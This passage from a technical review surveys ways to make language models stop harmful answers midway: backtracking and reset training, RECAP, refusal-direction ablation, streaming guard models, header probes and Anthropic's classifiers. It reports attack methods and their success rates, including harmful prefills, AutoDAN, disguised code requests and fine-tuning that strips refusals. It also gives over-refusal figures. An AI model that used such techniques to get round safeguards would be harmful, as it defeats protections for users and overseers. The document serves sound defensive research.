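Sel, Li and colleagues tested this on 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B failed 52% of the time, a version trained with resetting 45%, and the BSAFE version 9%. The comparison favours BSAFE because the test answers resemble its training data. It is also unclear what the resetting baseline was. Sel, Li and colleagues attribute it to Qi and colleagues, whose method adds a refusal to the answer without deleting anything, so the 45% may not be the failure rate for the reset token.

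The method barely changed scores on two sets of mathematics problems, but it made answers to ordinary chat requests worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, February 2026), by some of the same researchers, compared a model trained on BSAFE's data with a standard one on such requests. An AI judge preferred the BSAFE model's answer only 28.2% of the time. The artificial questions and answers had taught the model to write generic prose along with the corrections.

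The new study therefore started from good answers that the model had written itself, and inserted harmful passages at random but plausible places. The original answer supplied both the point to return to and the right continuation. With this data, the judge preferred the trained model's answer 49.4% of the time, close to an even split. The model now marks a bad passage with two tokens, one for the type of violation and one for the number of tokens to remove. This saves about 73 tokens per correction compared with repeating the passage. The software holds back a small amount of text so that it can remove a bad passage before the reader sees it.

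After this stage, Sel, Keshava and colleagues trained the model on its own answers with reinforcement learning. A second language model, the critic, checked each answer for violations. The rewards were as follows.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without stepping back | +1.0 |
| Stepped back from a real violation and continued well | +1.0 |
| Stepped back from a real violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
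| Stepped back when there was no violation | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in place | −1.0 |

A safe answer gets no more reward than a harmful one that the model successfully corrects. If corrections succeed 90% of the time, writing a violation and then trying to correct it gets an average reward of $0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times (-0.2) = 0.88$, so the model has only a weak incentive to avoid the violation in the first place.

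On harmful requests from a collection of real conversations, instruction-tuned models gave harmful answers 24% to 28% of the time. The rate was 14% to 17% for models trained only on the correction examples, and 1% to 2% for those that also had reinforcement learning. Most of the protection came from removing harmful text after the model had written it, although Sel, Keshava and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models inherently less likely to write such text. When they stopped one of these models from producing the step-back tokens, its rate rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 24% of the instruction-tuned version. The reliance on deletion makes little difference to readers on a service that applies it, but someone running the model without that software would lose most of the benefit.

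When the researchers inserted a harmful passage into the middle of an answer, models trained with either method continued harmfully 3% to 7% of the time, compared with 68% to 81% for the instruction-tuned models and 13% to 18% for circuit breakers. Reinforcement learning therefore had no clear added benefit on this test, which closely matched the correction examples.

Each model took about 800 hours of processing on specialised chips, more than two thirds of it for the reinforcement learning. With a less accurate critic, which judged 82% of validation examples correctly instead of about 98%, harmful answers on the ordinary requests rose only to between 2% and 4%.

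### Recovering within the reasoning

Developers can also train a reasoning model to recover within its written reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) describes RECAP, a reinforcement learning method in which the model sometimes starts from bad reasoning that another model wrote.

The training data consisted of 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful requests, the model's reasoning began with up to 500 words of a weaker model's reasoning towards an unsafe answer. For half of the harmless requests, it began with reasoning that argued for refusal. The reward depended only on the final answer, so in these cases the model had to abandon the reasoning it had been given to score well.

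The model made 16 attempts at each request, and training compared them with each other. Attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, received the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Training made the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely, but it ignored the supplied reasoning. If 4 of the 16 attempts recovered and received a reward of 1 while the rest received 0, each recovery scored about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the rare recoveries had a large influence. The model learned nothing from requests on which every attempt failed, so the method can only strengthen recoveries that sometimes happen already.

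Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with the reset token and with the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings. The table shows percentages for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. For the second column, the model's reasoning began with unsafe text from a weaker model. The last column shows results on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

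| Further training | Safe: harmful requests | Safe: same, with flawed reasoning | Safe: disguised harmful requests | Helpful: harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Reset token | 84.4 | 67.5 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 |

The reset token did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning when the reasoning began badly, and it also made the model less helpful. Two of the RECAP researchers had helped develop the reset token, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain its poor results. But the test suits RECAP better, because the reset token was designed for answers and the bad text in this test was in the reasoning. The reset-token model was also trained on fixed examples and preference pairs, without reinforcement learning, which could explain part of the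 gap.

RECAP held up in harder tests. When the researchers replaced all of the model's reasoning with unsafe text, so that it had to go straight to its answer, 98.1% of its answers were safe, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When they inserted unsafe reasoning up to three times, letting the model recover in between, the figures were 97.4% and 69.7%. People who graded a sample of 250 answers also rated RECAP's as safer (92.8% compared with 82.0%), so the improvement doesn't depend on an AI judge.

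This training works only if the supplied reasoning is flawed. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning for the harmful requests instead, the model ended up less safe than with no supplied reasoning, because it could earn the reward just by following what it was given. When every harmful request came with a flawed opening, the model never practised starting its own reasoning safely, so the training worked less well than when only half of them did.

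Recovering during the reasoning is in some ways easier than recovering during the answer. The model can take as long as it needs, it hasn't started answering the reader, and the reader may never see the false start. RECAP's results therefore don't show that a model would stop 300 tokens into an answer. The test that replaced all the reasoning comes closer to showing this, but the model could still refuse in the first words of its answer.

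### Training without the refusal signal

The methods so far change the text that a model starts from. Xie and colleagues changed its activations as well. They began with the refusal direction, which Nguyen and colleagues later removed from several models. During training, Xie and colleagues removed it at random and still required the model to refuse harmful requests:

$$h_t' = h_t - q\, m_t\, \hat{u}\hat{u}^{\top} h_t$$

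Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ in one layer, and $\hat{u}$ is the refusal direction. $q$ is drawn once for the layer and $m_t$ once for each token, and each is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The value that worked best, $p = 0.5$, removed the direction from an activation a quarter of the time. The idea is that many attacks work by suppressing this direction, so a model that has learned to refuse without it should resist attacks it has never seen. Training took about 45 minutes on one chip, using 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 harmless ones that models tend to refuse.

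On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of prefills fell from 86.8% to 0.4%, and the success rate of an attack that disguises requests as computer code fell from 87.1% to 0.2%. Training on harmful openings alone had left the code attack's success rate at 46.7%. On Mistral-7B, however, the disguised requests still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Llama's score on a test of conversational ability fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

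The training also included harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. When Xie and colleagues left these out and kept the random removal, prefills succeeded 83.7% of the time, almost as often as before training. When they kept the openings and left out the removal, prefills succeeded only 3.0% of the time, but deleting the refusal direction produced harmful answers 77.7% of the time. Each part of the training protected the model against the type of disturbance it included but did little against the other. This is evidence against the idea that a sturdier refusal mechanism would restart by itself mid-answer.

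### The effect on harmless requests

Recovery training may teach a model to abandon good answers too, but it doesn't have to. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method. It refused 12.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 14.0% before the training. On seven tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, its refusal rate rose by at most half a percentage point.

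The effect on over-refusal varies between models. Xie and colleagues found that adding harmful openings to ordinary refusal training lowered over-refusal in Llama-3 from 39.5% to 20.0%, but raised it in Gemma from 20.0% to 28.5%. When they also removed the refusal direction at random, over-refusal fell in Llama-2 from 43.0% to 21.5% and in Mistral from 36.0% to 8.5%, but rose slightly in Gemma, from 28.5% to 30.5%. In Llama-3, it rose with the probability of removal, $p$, from 20.0% with no removal to 28.5% at $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% at $p = 1$.

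The preference pairs used to train the reset token may explain why models reset unnecessarily. The pairs discourage switching from a safe answer to a harmful one, but not from a safe answer to an equally safe refusal. Zhang, Chi and colleagues considered adding pairs to discourage the second kind of switch but left them out for simplicity. Their Llama model reset about half of its answers to harmful requests, although a version without the token gave harmful answers to only about one in twenty. They acknowledge that the models sometimes reset after a safe start. On a harmful request this only delays the response, but on a harmless request that sounds dangerous it could replace a good answer with a refusal.

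RECAP is the clearest case of recovery training that made a model more helpful, probably because it trained recovery in both directions. In the example about killing a Python process, two models' reasoning began with the same words, which called the question unsafe. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning then refused to answer, while the RECAP model considered safe ways to close a program and gave instructions. The step-back method penalizes unnecessary corrections, which should have a similar effect, but Sel, Keshava and colleagues measured its side effects on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Few questions in such tests sound dangerous, so they would reveal little over-refusal.

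### Do models learn to recover, or to recover where they practised?

Qi and colleagues trained on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens and tested with prefills of up to 40, so the test prefills were all within the range of lengths used in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested much longer harmful prefills, of 500 tokens. The recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of these requests, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% without recovery training.

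This result partly supports both answers to the question. The model refused more often at 500 tokens than it should have if it had learned only to refuse within the first 100. But refusals declined steadily as the prefills grew longer, whereas depth should have made little difference if the model had learned to stop whenever its answer was harmful. The count also included only set phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it may have missed some recoveries. The true figure at 500 tokens could therefore be higher, but missed recoveries would explain the decline only if deeper recoveries were also slower or less explicit.

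Evidence for a more general ability comes mainly from RECAP. Peng and colleagues found that, after a flawed opening, the model first questioned its own reasoning in the first quarter of the text it wrote 31% of the time, in the second 32%, in the third 25% and in the last 12%. A model that had only learned to detect the boundary between supplied text and its own would have reacted near the start. When no reasoning was supplied, the model still questioned its own in 74% of cases, compared with 44% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Flawed reasoning from a model of a different family worked just as well for training, so the ability isn't tied to one model's style.

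In RECAP's training, longer flawed openings generally made the model safer up to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model came to depend too much on the supplied text. Training on ever longer openings may therefore not be a simple way to extend recovery.

Real failures can also differ from the training examples in ways other than depth. In Qi and colleagues' data, the answer is harmful from its first words, but a real answer may be acceptable for a long stretch before it drifts. The poor result for resetting in the *BSAFE* test is consistent with this difference, though the doubts about that baseline make it weak evidence. The step-back method covers such cases by putting harmful passages at random places in good answers, but Sel, Keshava and colleagues don't report how its success changes with depth.

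A direct test would vary training depth and test depth separately. Researchers could train one copy of a model on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens and another only on openings of 400 to 500, then test both at 25, 250 and 1,000 tokens. If each copy recovered best near the depths it was trained on, developers would need examples from the whole length of an answer. If both recovered about equally well at every depth, a few hundred short examples might be enough, and the decline in Gemma would need another explanation, such as a long harmful text making further harmful text more likely.

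Later fine-tuning can also remove a model's ability to recover. Sel, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their Gemma-2-9B model on 100 harmful examples while protecting its first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues had done. It still refused most direct requests, but with a prefill it gave harmful answers 80.3% of the time. When they instead protected the positions where the model was likely to produce a backtracking token, that rate was 7.7%. The model's opening refusals and its later recoveries needed separate protection.

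## Can a check during generation interrupt a harmful answer?

Fine-tuning can undo recovery training because both change the model's weights. Another approach leaves the model as it is and uses the surrounding software to test the answer as the model writes it. If the software finds harm, it stops the answer, whether or not the model would have stopped by itself.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues built two such checks, which they call Any-Depth Alignment. Both rely on the assistant header. Refusals come straight after this header in refusal training, so the researchers expected its tokens to carry much of what the model had learned about refusing. If so, inserting a second header partway through a harmful answer should make the model refuse.

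### Starting the turn again on a copy

The first version works in four steps:

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It reuses the calculations it has stored for the text so far.
2. It adds an assistant header after the unfinished answer in the copy.
3. The model writes up to 20 tokens after that header.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and shows the refusal to the user. Otherwise it throws the copy away and the original continues.

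Suppose the bookshop's assistant is 100 tokens into a plot summary when the software adds the second header to a copy. In the copy, the model is starting a new message below the unfinished summary. Its generation depth is back to zero, where it normally refuses, so it may write that it can't give away the ending. If it doesn't refuse, the reader never sees the copy.

This check needs no training, but it is only as reliable as the model's refusals. It also takes extra computing because the model must write 20 test tokens for every 100 tokens of answer.

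### Reading the header's activations

The second version doesn't wait for the model to write anything. The software adds the header to a copy, runs the model over it once, and passes the activation $h$ at one of the header tokens to a linear probe:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}h + b)}}$$

The probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. If it classifies the answer as harmful, the software stops it.

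To train the probe, Zhang and colleagues cut answers to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which gave them 600,000 examples. Probes on the header classified more than 99.5% of validation examples correctly in every model family they tried. Probes on the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse. The token that names the assistant's role was often the best place to read, and an inserted line break worked much worse than any part of the header.

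Harmfulness also became easier to detect at the inserted header as the answer grew longer. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the request. Deeper into the answer, they separated clearly at the header but became more mixed at the last ordinary token. In one example from Gemma-2, features linked to refusing stayed almost inactive throughout a harmful answer, then rose sharply at the header.

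The overlap at the start seems to conflict with Kwon, whose probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly before the answer began. The results probably differ because the studies used different requests. Kwon compared blunt harmful requests with ordinary instructions, while Zhang and colleagues used real conversations and jailbreak attempts, in which the wording can hide the purpose. When a request is ambiguous, its purpose becomes clear in the answer.

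The near-perfect accuracy may be misleading. According to the appendix, the harmful training answers came from the misbehaving GPT model that also wrote the long prefills, while the harmless ones came from public collections. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise that model's writing, which would also become easier as the text got longer. This probably doesn't explain all of the accuracy, because the probe also caught harmful answers that the tested models had written themselves.

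### Results up to 2,500 tokens

The probe stopped nearly 100% of harmful prefills in all open models, at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. The version that waits for a written refusal stopped more than 95% of them in most well-aligned models. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% with 500-token prefills, compared with less than 25% at 100 tokens without the check. The probe needs access to activations, which outsiders can't get through Anthropic's service.

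On a DeepSeek reasoning model that refuses less readily, the written check did worse, but the probe still caught almost all harmful answers. The model's activations differed between harmful and harmless answers, even though the model often failed to refuse when given a fresh start.

Zhang and colleagues compared their checks with a self-reflection prompt, which asks the model whether its previous response was harmful, and a guard model, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The second column shows the range across four sets of harmful requests, and the last two columns show how often a check stopped harmless answers.

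| Check | Stopped after a 500-token harmful prefill | False stops on XSTest | Highest rate of false stops on seven ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection prompt | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Header, written refusal | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Header, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The probe did best overall. IBM's Granite Guardian came close on the prefills, stopping between 95.6% and 99.6% of them. Self-reflection caught more harmful answers than the written check but raised far more false alarms on harmless questions that sound dangerous. It also failed on reasoning models, which must write at length before producing a useful verdict.

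The false-stop figures include only alarms from the checks. Gemma also refuses some XSTest questions by itself, and a check that runs alongside the model does not reduce those refusals.

Prefills test only openings that someone else supplied, so the researchers also ran four automated attacks that rewrite the user's message and let the model write the whole answer. Checking every 25 tokens, the probe cut the attacks' success rate on Gemma from more than 50% to 2%. Recovery training hardly helped against these attacks. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% against the original.

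An attack in this test counted as successful only if no check stopped the answer. A stop after 300 harmful tokens scored the same as a stop after 25, so the 2% doesn't measure how much harmful text a reader would have seen. If checks are 100 tokens apart and harm begins at a random point between them, the model writes an average of about 50 harmful tokens before the next check, even if the check never misses. A service could hold back text until it passes a check, but readers would wait longer.

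The probe also remained effective after fine-tuning much better than recovery training did. After 50 training steps on ordinary instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps. When the models were fine-tuned on harmful answers, the probe stopped about 90% of them on Gemma and nearly all on Llama-2.

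Each probe reading took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, however long the answer was. A guard model of similar size that reread a 10,000-token answer needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes.

### Monitoring only the request

A monitor can also read only the request. A prefill comes after the request and doesn't change the model's activations there, so it cannot affect such a monitor. It also cannot affect a separate classifier that receives only the user's message. Kwon points out that commercial input classifiers already work this way.

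On AdvBench requests and ordinary instructions, Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request and no harmless ones. Since the prefill doesn't change what the probe reads, this result measures only how well the probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It did much worse on less familiar requests. Harmful requests phrased like its training examples scored 0.97 on average, but differently worded ones from XSTest averaged 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5. The probe also wrongly flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless questions.

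Kwon tried to fix this by training the probe on harmful requests from several sources. The probe then caught more of the differently worded requests, but it flagged 64% of the harmless questions. It is immune to prefills, but it isn't a good detector. It also isn't immune to attacks that disguise the request, because those change the text it reads.

Even an accurate request monitor would have to guess what the model is going to write. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) notes that a request gets the same label whichever model answers it, so the classifier has to reject every request that could lead any model to a harmful answer. The question about killing a Python process sounds dangerous by itself, but the first few lines of the answer make it clear that the question is about closing a computer program. This may be one reason the header probe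 flagged so few of the XSTest questions, though it ran on larger models than Kwon's.

### Guard models that follow the answer as it appears

Most guard models judge an answer after the model has finished it. If the service streams the answer, showing text as the model produces it, the user may already have read everything by then. Zhang and colleagues described GPT-5's apps in October 2025 as working this way. Several newer guards score the text as it arrives.

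The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard with two parts. One labels the request, and the surrounding software uses that label to decide whether to let an answer begin. The other labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. Adding one label per token shouldn't require reprocessing the whole answer each time, so the overhead that Zhang and colleagues measured for ordinary guard models may not apply to this guard.

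Judging every token creates many chances for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

of harmless 500-token answers. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) therefore stops an answer only after it has flagged a set number of tokens, $k$. With $k = 3$, the rate in this example falls to about 1.4%. Real errors probably come in clusters, which would make the improvement smaller, and a higher $k$ lets more harmful text through before the stop.

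*Predict, Don't React* (2026) tries to stop an answer before it becomes harmful. Its guard, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. To create the training targets, the researchers had a model complete each partial answer several times and averaged the harmfulness of the results:

$$V(x, y_{\leq t}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\left(x,\, y_{\leq t},\, y^{(n)}_{>t}\right)$$

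Here $y_{\leq t}$ is the answer so far, $y^{(n)}_{>t}$ is one of $N$ possible continuations, and $H$ scores the complete answer. If 8 of 20 continuations were harmful and scored 1, and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.4. No one has to mark the exact token at which an answer became unsafe, but the guard may stop an answer because of something the model would never have written.

The gain from forecasting was small. StreamGuard with 8 billion parameters scored 81.9 on partial answers, compared with 80.4 for the strict version of Qwen3Guard's streaming model. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful answers a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal, a score of 81.9 would mean the guard missed about 18% of harmful answers and about 18% of its alarms were false. A version with 1 billion parameters scored almost as well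 (81.3) and had a miss rate of 3.5% in a streaming test.

Scores like these can also overstate how much a guard relies on the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that in typical test collections, nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token, so a guard can do well by judging the request alone. Such a guard would fail in the cases where a streaming guard is most useful, such as a role-play that drifts or a conversation that escalates slowly. HaloGuard 2.0, a 0.8-billion-parameter guard released in November 2026, is meant to avoid this shortcut.

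The long prefill tests of Any-Depth Alignment have the same weakness, because the requests in AdvBench are openly harmful. When the model refuses after an inserted header, it may be reacting to the request instead of the answer. Reacting to the request is enough to defeat a prefill, but the tests don't show that the check would catch an answer that turns harmful after three paragraphs when the request was acceptable.

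### Classifiers on Anthropic's service

Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's commercial products use streaming classifiers that can cut off an answer while the user is receiving it, according to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*. The developer's software then gets a normal response marked as a refusal, along with any text the model had already produced. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text without this mark.

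Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial answer when a classifier stops it midway. Their software can delete the text from the screen, but the user may have already read it. Developers also have to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier, or further messages in the same conversation will lead to more refusals.

Classifiers now cover more subjects. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that check both requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current refusal categories include cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a general category for other breaches of the usage policy. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model runs a biology classifier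 in addition to the cybersecurity one.

Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger the classifiers, and its billing rules give a rough idea of where this happens most. When a classifier refuses a request before the model has written anything, the company charges for it only in categories where it has measured few false positives. As of September 2026, these were biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction. Cybersecurity and the general category were not included, which suggests that false positives are more common there. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the text already streamed, whatever the category.

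When a check stops an answer, developers can have another Claude model take over, in some cases a less capable one, so the user doesn't have to get a refusal. If the answer was streaming, the second model continues from the partial text, which stays visible to the user. Otherwise, the service discards the partial text and the second model starts from the beginning.

The streaming arrangement resembles a prefill, since the second model continues an opening it didn't write. It is harder to abuse than a prefill, because the first model wrote the opening and the user can influence it only through the conversation. But the prefill experiments are a reason to test whether the second model is more likely to answer harmfully when it continues a partial answer than when it starts over.

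### Withdrawing prefill

Anthropic closed the most direct way to supply the opening of a model's answer when it withdrew prefill on 5 February 2026, with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). A request with a prefill to that model or a later one now returns an error. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's guide still lists as a current model, predates the change.

Anthropic's stated reason for this change is that its models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. It doesn't present the change as a safety measure. Developers who used a prefill to get JSON can instead use structured outputs, a feature that makes the answer fit a format they specify. Anthropic advises those who used one to get past unnecessary refusals to write a clear request, because Claude has become better at judging when to refuse.

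A newer rule makes it harder to alter earlier parts of a conversation. When a developer sends back a block of Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning, Anthropic's service checks whether anything before that block has changed since the model produced it. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, the service returns an error by default if it finds a change, though developers can choose to drop the affected reasoning instead. The rule protects only text before such a block, so it isn't a general test of who wrote each message.

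All these measures require the company to control the software around the model. Someone who runs an open model can switch off a guard model or remove the inserted headers, so Zhang and colleagues recommend their method mainly for models that a company runs on its own servers.

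## What do error taxonomies suggest for designing refusal?

When Anthropic withdrew prefill, it removed a way for an answer to go wrong instead of training the model to resist it. Equipment designers often face the same choice. Norman's *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) traces each type of slip to the system features that encourage it. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* lists the main conclusions. Mode errors call for clearer feedback about the system's state, capture errors call for command sequences that don't overlap, and people who lose track of an intention need reminders. The system should also be insensitive to errors, since people will make them anyway.

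Most failed refusals aren't capture errors, so these rules don't automatically apply to models. They do suggest five proposals that researchers can test.

### What stops people forgetting a step

Some of the best evidence on preventing slips concerns the postcompletion error, in which someone achieves their main goal and forgets the step that follows, such as taking their bank card from a cash machine. In *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, Byrne and Bovair (1997) studied this error using a computer game in which players had to switch off a tracking device after destroying an enemy ship. Players with good working memory and no second memory task forgot about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for players with poorer working memory and a second memory task. Byrne and Bovair suggested that the main goal keeps its steps active in memory, so the last step loses this support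 as soon as the player achieves the goal.

*The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes two attempts, using the same game, to prevent postcompletion errors, in which people forget a final step after reaching their goal. In *Cue effectiveness in mitigating postcompletion errors in a routine procedural task* (2008), Chung and Byrne found that a cue just before the final step eliminated the error, but a static cue earlier in the task had no reliable effect. Byrne and Davis (2006) tried praise, reports of poor performance and retraining, but none worked better than practice alone. The error disappeared only when they changed the game so that the step came before the goal.

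A refusal normally comes at the start of an answer, so a failed refusal isn't a forgotten last step. The more general lesson is that redesign and well-timed cues worked better than encouragement or criticism.

### Make the wrong path unavailable

In *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, Ratwani and Trafton (2011) point out that many cash machines now have customers swipe their card, so there is no card left in the machine to forget. In a later essay, Norman describes a system whose designers had left a dangerous action possible. The Soviet Union lost its Phobos 1 spacecraft in 1988 after a ground controller omitted one letter from a series of commands, which started a test sequence intended only for use on the ground. Norman blames the design of the command language, and an obvious repair would be to make ground tests impossible in flight.

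For a model, this means rejecting prefills, which closes that route completely on a company's own service. When a model starts a harmful answer itself, the software may have happened to pick an unlikely opening. If a refusal is always the bookshop assistant's most likely opening, always picking the most likely token would make it refuse 100 times in 100 instead of 99. Qi and colleagues' results support this, since Llama's refusals became much less reliable when they varied the randomness settings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) develops a way to preserve refusals when sampling is very random. But controlling randomness doesn't help when the request makes a compliant opening the most likely one.

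### Make diverging sequences look different early

In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii sent the public a false missile alert. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), the US Federal Communications Commission criticised the alert software because drills and real alerts had the same screens, wording and confirmation steps. UXmatters treats the employee's action as a mistake, not a slip, but notes that this design could easily lead to slips.

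A prefill creates a similar problem, because the model receives it in the same format as its own words. The software can identify the words someone else supplied, so it could put a special token before them. Developers could then train the model to assess marked text before continuing it. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a marker. The nearest evidence comes from the warning that made Claude Opus 4.5 more resistant to planted text, though that warning also included an instruction to resist.

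When pressure builds over several turns, the harmless and harmful conversations look the same until the last request. The bookshop's assistant could separate them earlier by saying in its first reply that it will discuss anything except the ending. That statement would stay in the conversation, so the model's tendency to continue what is already there might support a later refusal. This is also untested, and it would be tiresome for readers who never wanted to know the ending. The rule helps little with answers the model starts itself, since refusing and complying already differ from the first words.

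### Put checks where the goal is most easily lost

Li and colleagues tested when people are most likely to forget a step. In their first experiment, 31 students operated a simulated doughnut machine and had to clean it after each order. Some orders included a 75-second interruption. When an interruption came just before the cleaning step, students forgot to clean the machine 29.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it came earlier and 8.6% when there was none. On the other steps, students chose the wrong next step 22.6% of the time immediately after an interruption and 1.1% of the time later. Li and colleagues think that each action normally prompts the next, and that an interruption breaks this link.

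For a model, the equivalent of a well-timed cue is a signal of harm that is present while it generates its response. Kwon found that adding the harm direction to the tokens of the request did nothing, but adding it early in the response restored many refusals. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a related result in a multilingual model. The effect of a harm signal on refusal faded within about two layers when researchers added it during a single pass, but refusals returned when they added it again for every new token. This resembles Chung and Byrne's result only loosely, because the layers of a model aren't successive steps in a task.

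### The middle of a sentence or the end?

The human studies don't agree on a single place for a check. *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task* (Botvinick and Bylsma, 2005) found that interruptions in the middle of a subtask did the most harm, which suggests checking there. In the doughnut task, all the interruptions came between subtasks, so it didn't test the effect of interrupting people in the middle of one.

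Research on models suggests that refusals instead tend to start at boundaries, such as the end of a sentence or the start of an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku began to refuse only after finishing its sentence. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) gave several open models harmful requests that broke off mid-sentence. The models were more likely to refuse after completing the sentence, and refusals came later still when an instruction discouraged the model from ending it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that in six Qwen models that reason before they answer, harmfulness was detectable at every position sampled, but the activity that strongly promotes a refusal was concentrated where the answer begins.

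Kim and colleagues also tried training models to refuse in the middle of a sentence. The training helped a Llama model with some of the phrasings used in training, but did little for most others and sometimes made the model more vulnerable. Qwen3-4B produced harmful text more often afterwards. The researchers think the training conflicted with its usual style, which is to reinterpret a harmful request safely instead of refusing outright.

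The two kinds of study appear to conflict because they answer different questions. Interruption studies suggest where to look for errors, since they show where people lose track of a goal, while the sentence results suggest beginning recovery where a model can most easily change direction. A monitor can therefore check mid-sentence, and the software can let the model finish that sentence before refusing. If sentences average 25 tokens, the wait adds about 12 tokens. For severe harm, the software should cut the answer off at once. It also needs a maximum wait, since a sentence can go on indefinitely.

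Zhang and colleagues insert an assistant header into a copy of the conversation, which creates a boundary where needed instead of waiting for one. Researchers could compare an immediate stop, a stop at the end of the sentence, and a new header by using the same monitor to trigger each.

Designers could also find out where a particular answer becomes hard to reverse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) does this for written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model finish it ten times from that point, and scored the resulting answers for harm. The same method would work on half-written answers.

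### Keep the monitor separate from the producer

The Federal Communications Commission also criticised Hawaii's software for letting one employee both issue and confirm an alert. A second person might have caught the error because they would have had to judge the alert for themselves.

Ratwani and Trafton built a separate monitor for postcompletion errors. It tracks a person's eye movements during a computer task and warns them when they are about to forget the last step. In the underlying formula, looking at the button for that step cut the odds of an error by a factor of about 300, while each additional point the person looked at before acting nearly doubled them. The system prevented errors in real time. They see it as an alternative where redesign would be too expensive, as in an aircraft cockpit.

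For a model, the equivalent is a separate classifier that monitors the answer but doesn't generate it. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes a competition inside models between attention heads that promote continuing and heads that promote safety. The classifier avoids this competition because it doesn't have to continue the text.

Researchers have tested this proposal more than the other four, and the header probe and several guard models caught nearly all long harmful prefills. A guard model has its own weights, but a probe depends on the model it checks, so a change to that model could also affect the probe. Either monitor must also be able to stop the answer when it detects a problem.

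### Make actions reversible

In lecture slides on interface design, Holleis (2009) recommends making actions reversible and reducing the effects of errors, though he notes that the latter is difficult. The text editor that destroyed a whole manuscript had no way to undo the action.

A model's words can be taken back until someone reads them. The reset and step-back methods rely on this, so the software may have to hold back the most recent part of the answer. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back 100 tokens delays the reader by two seconds.

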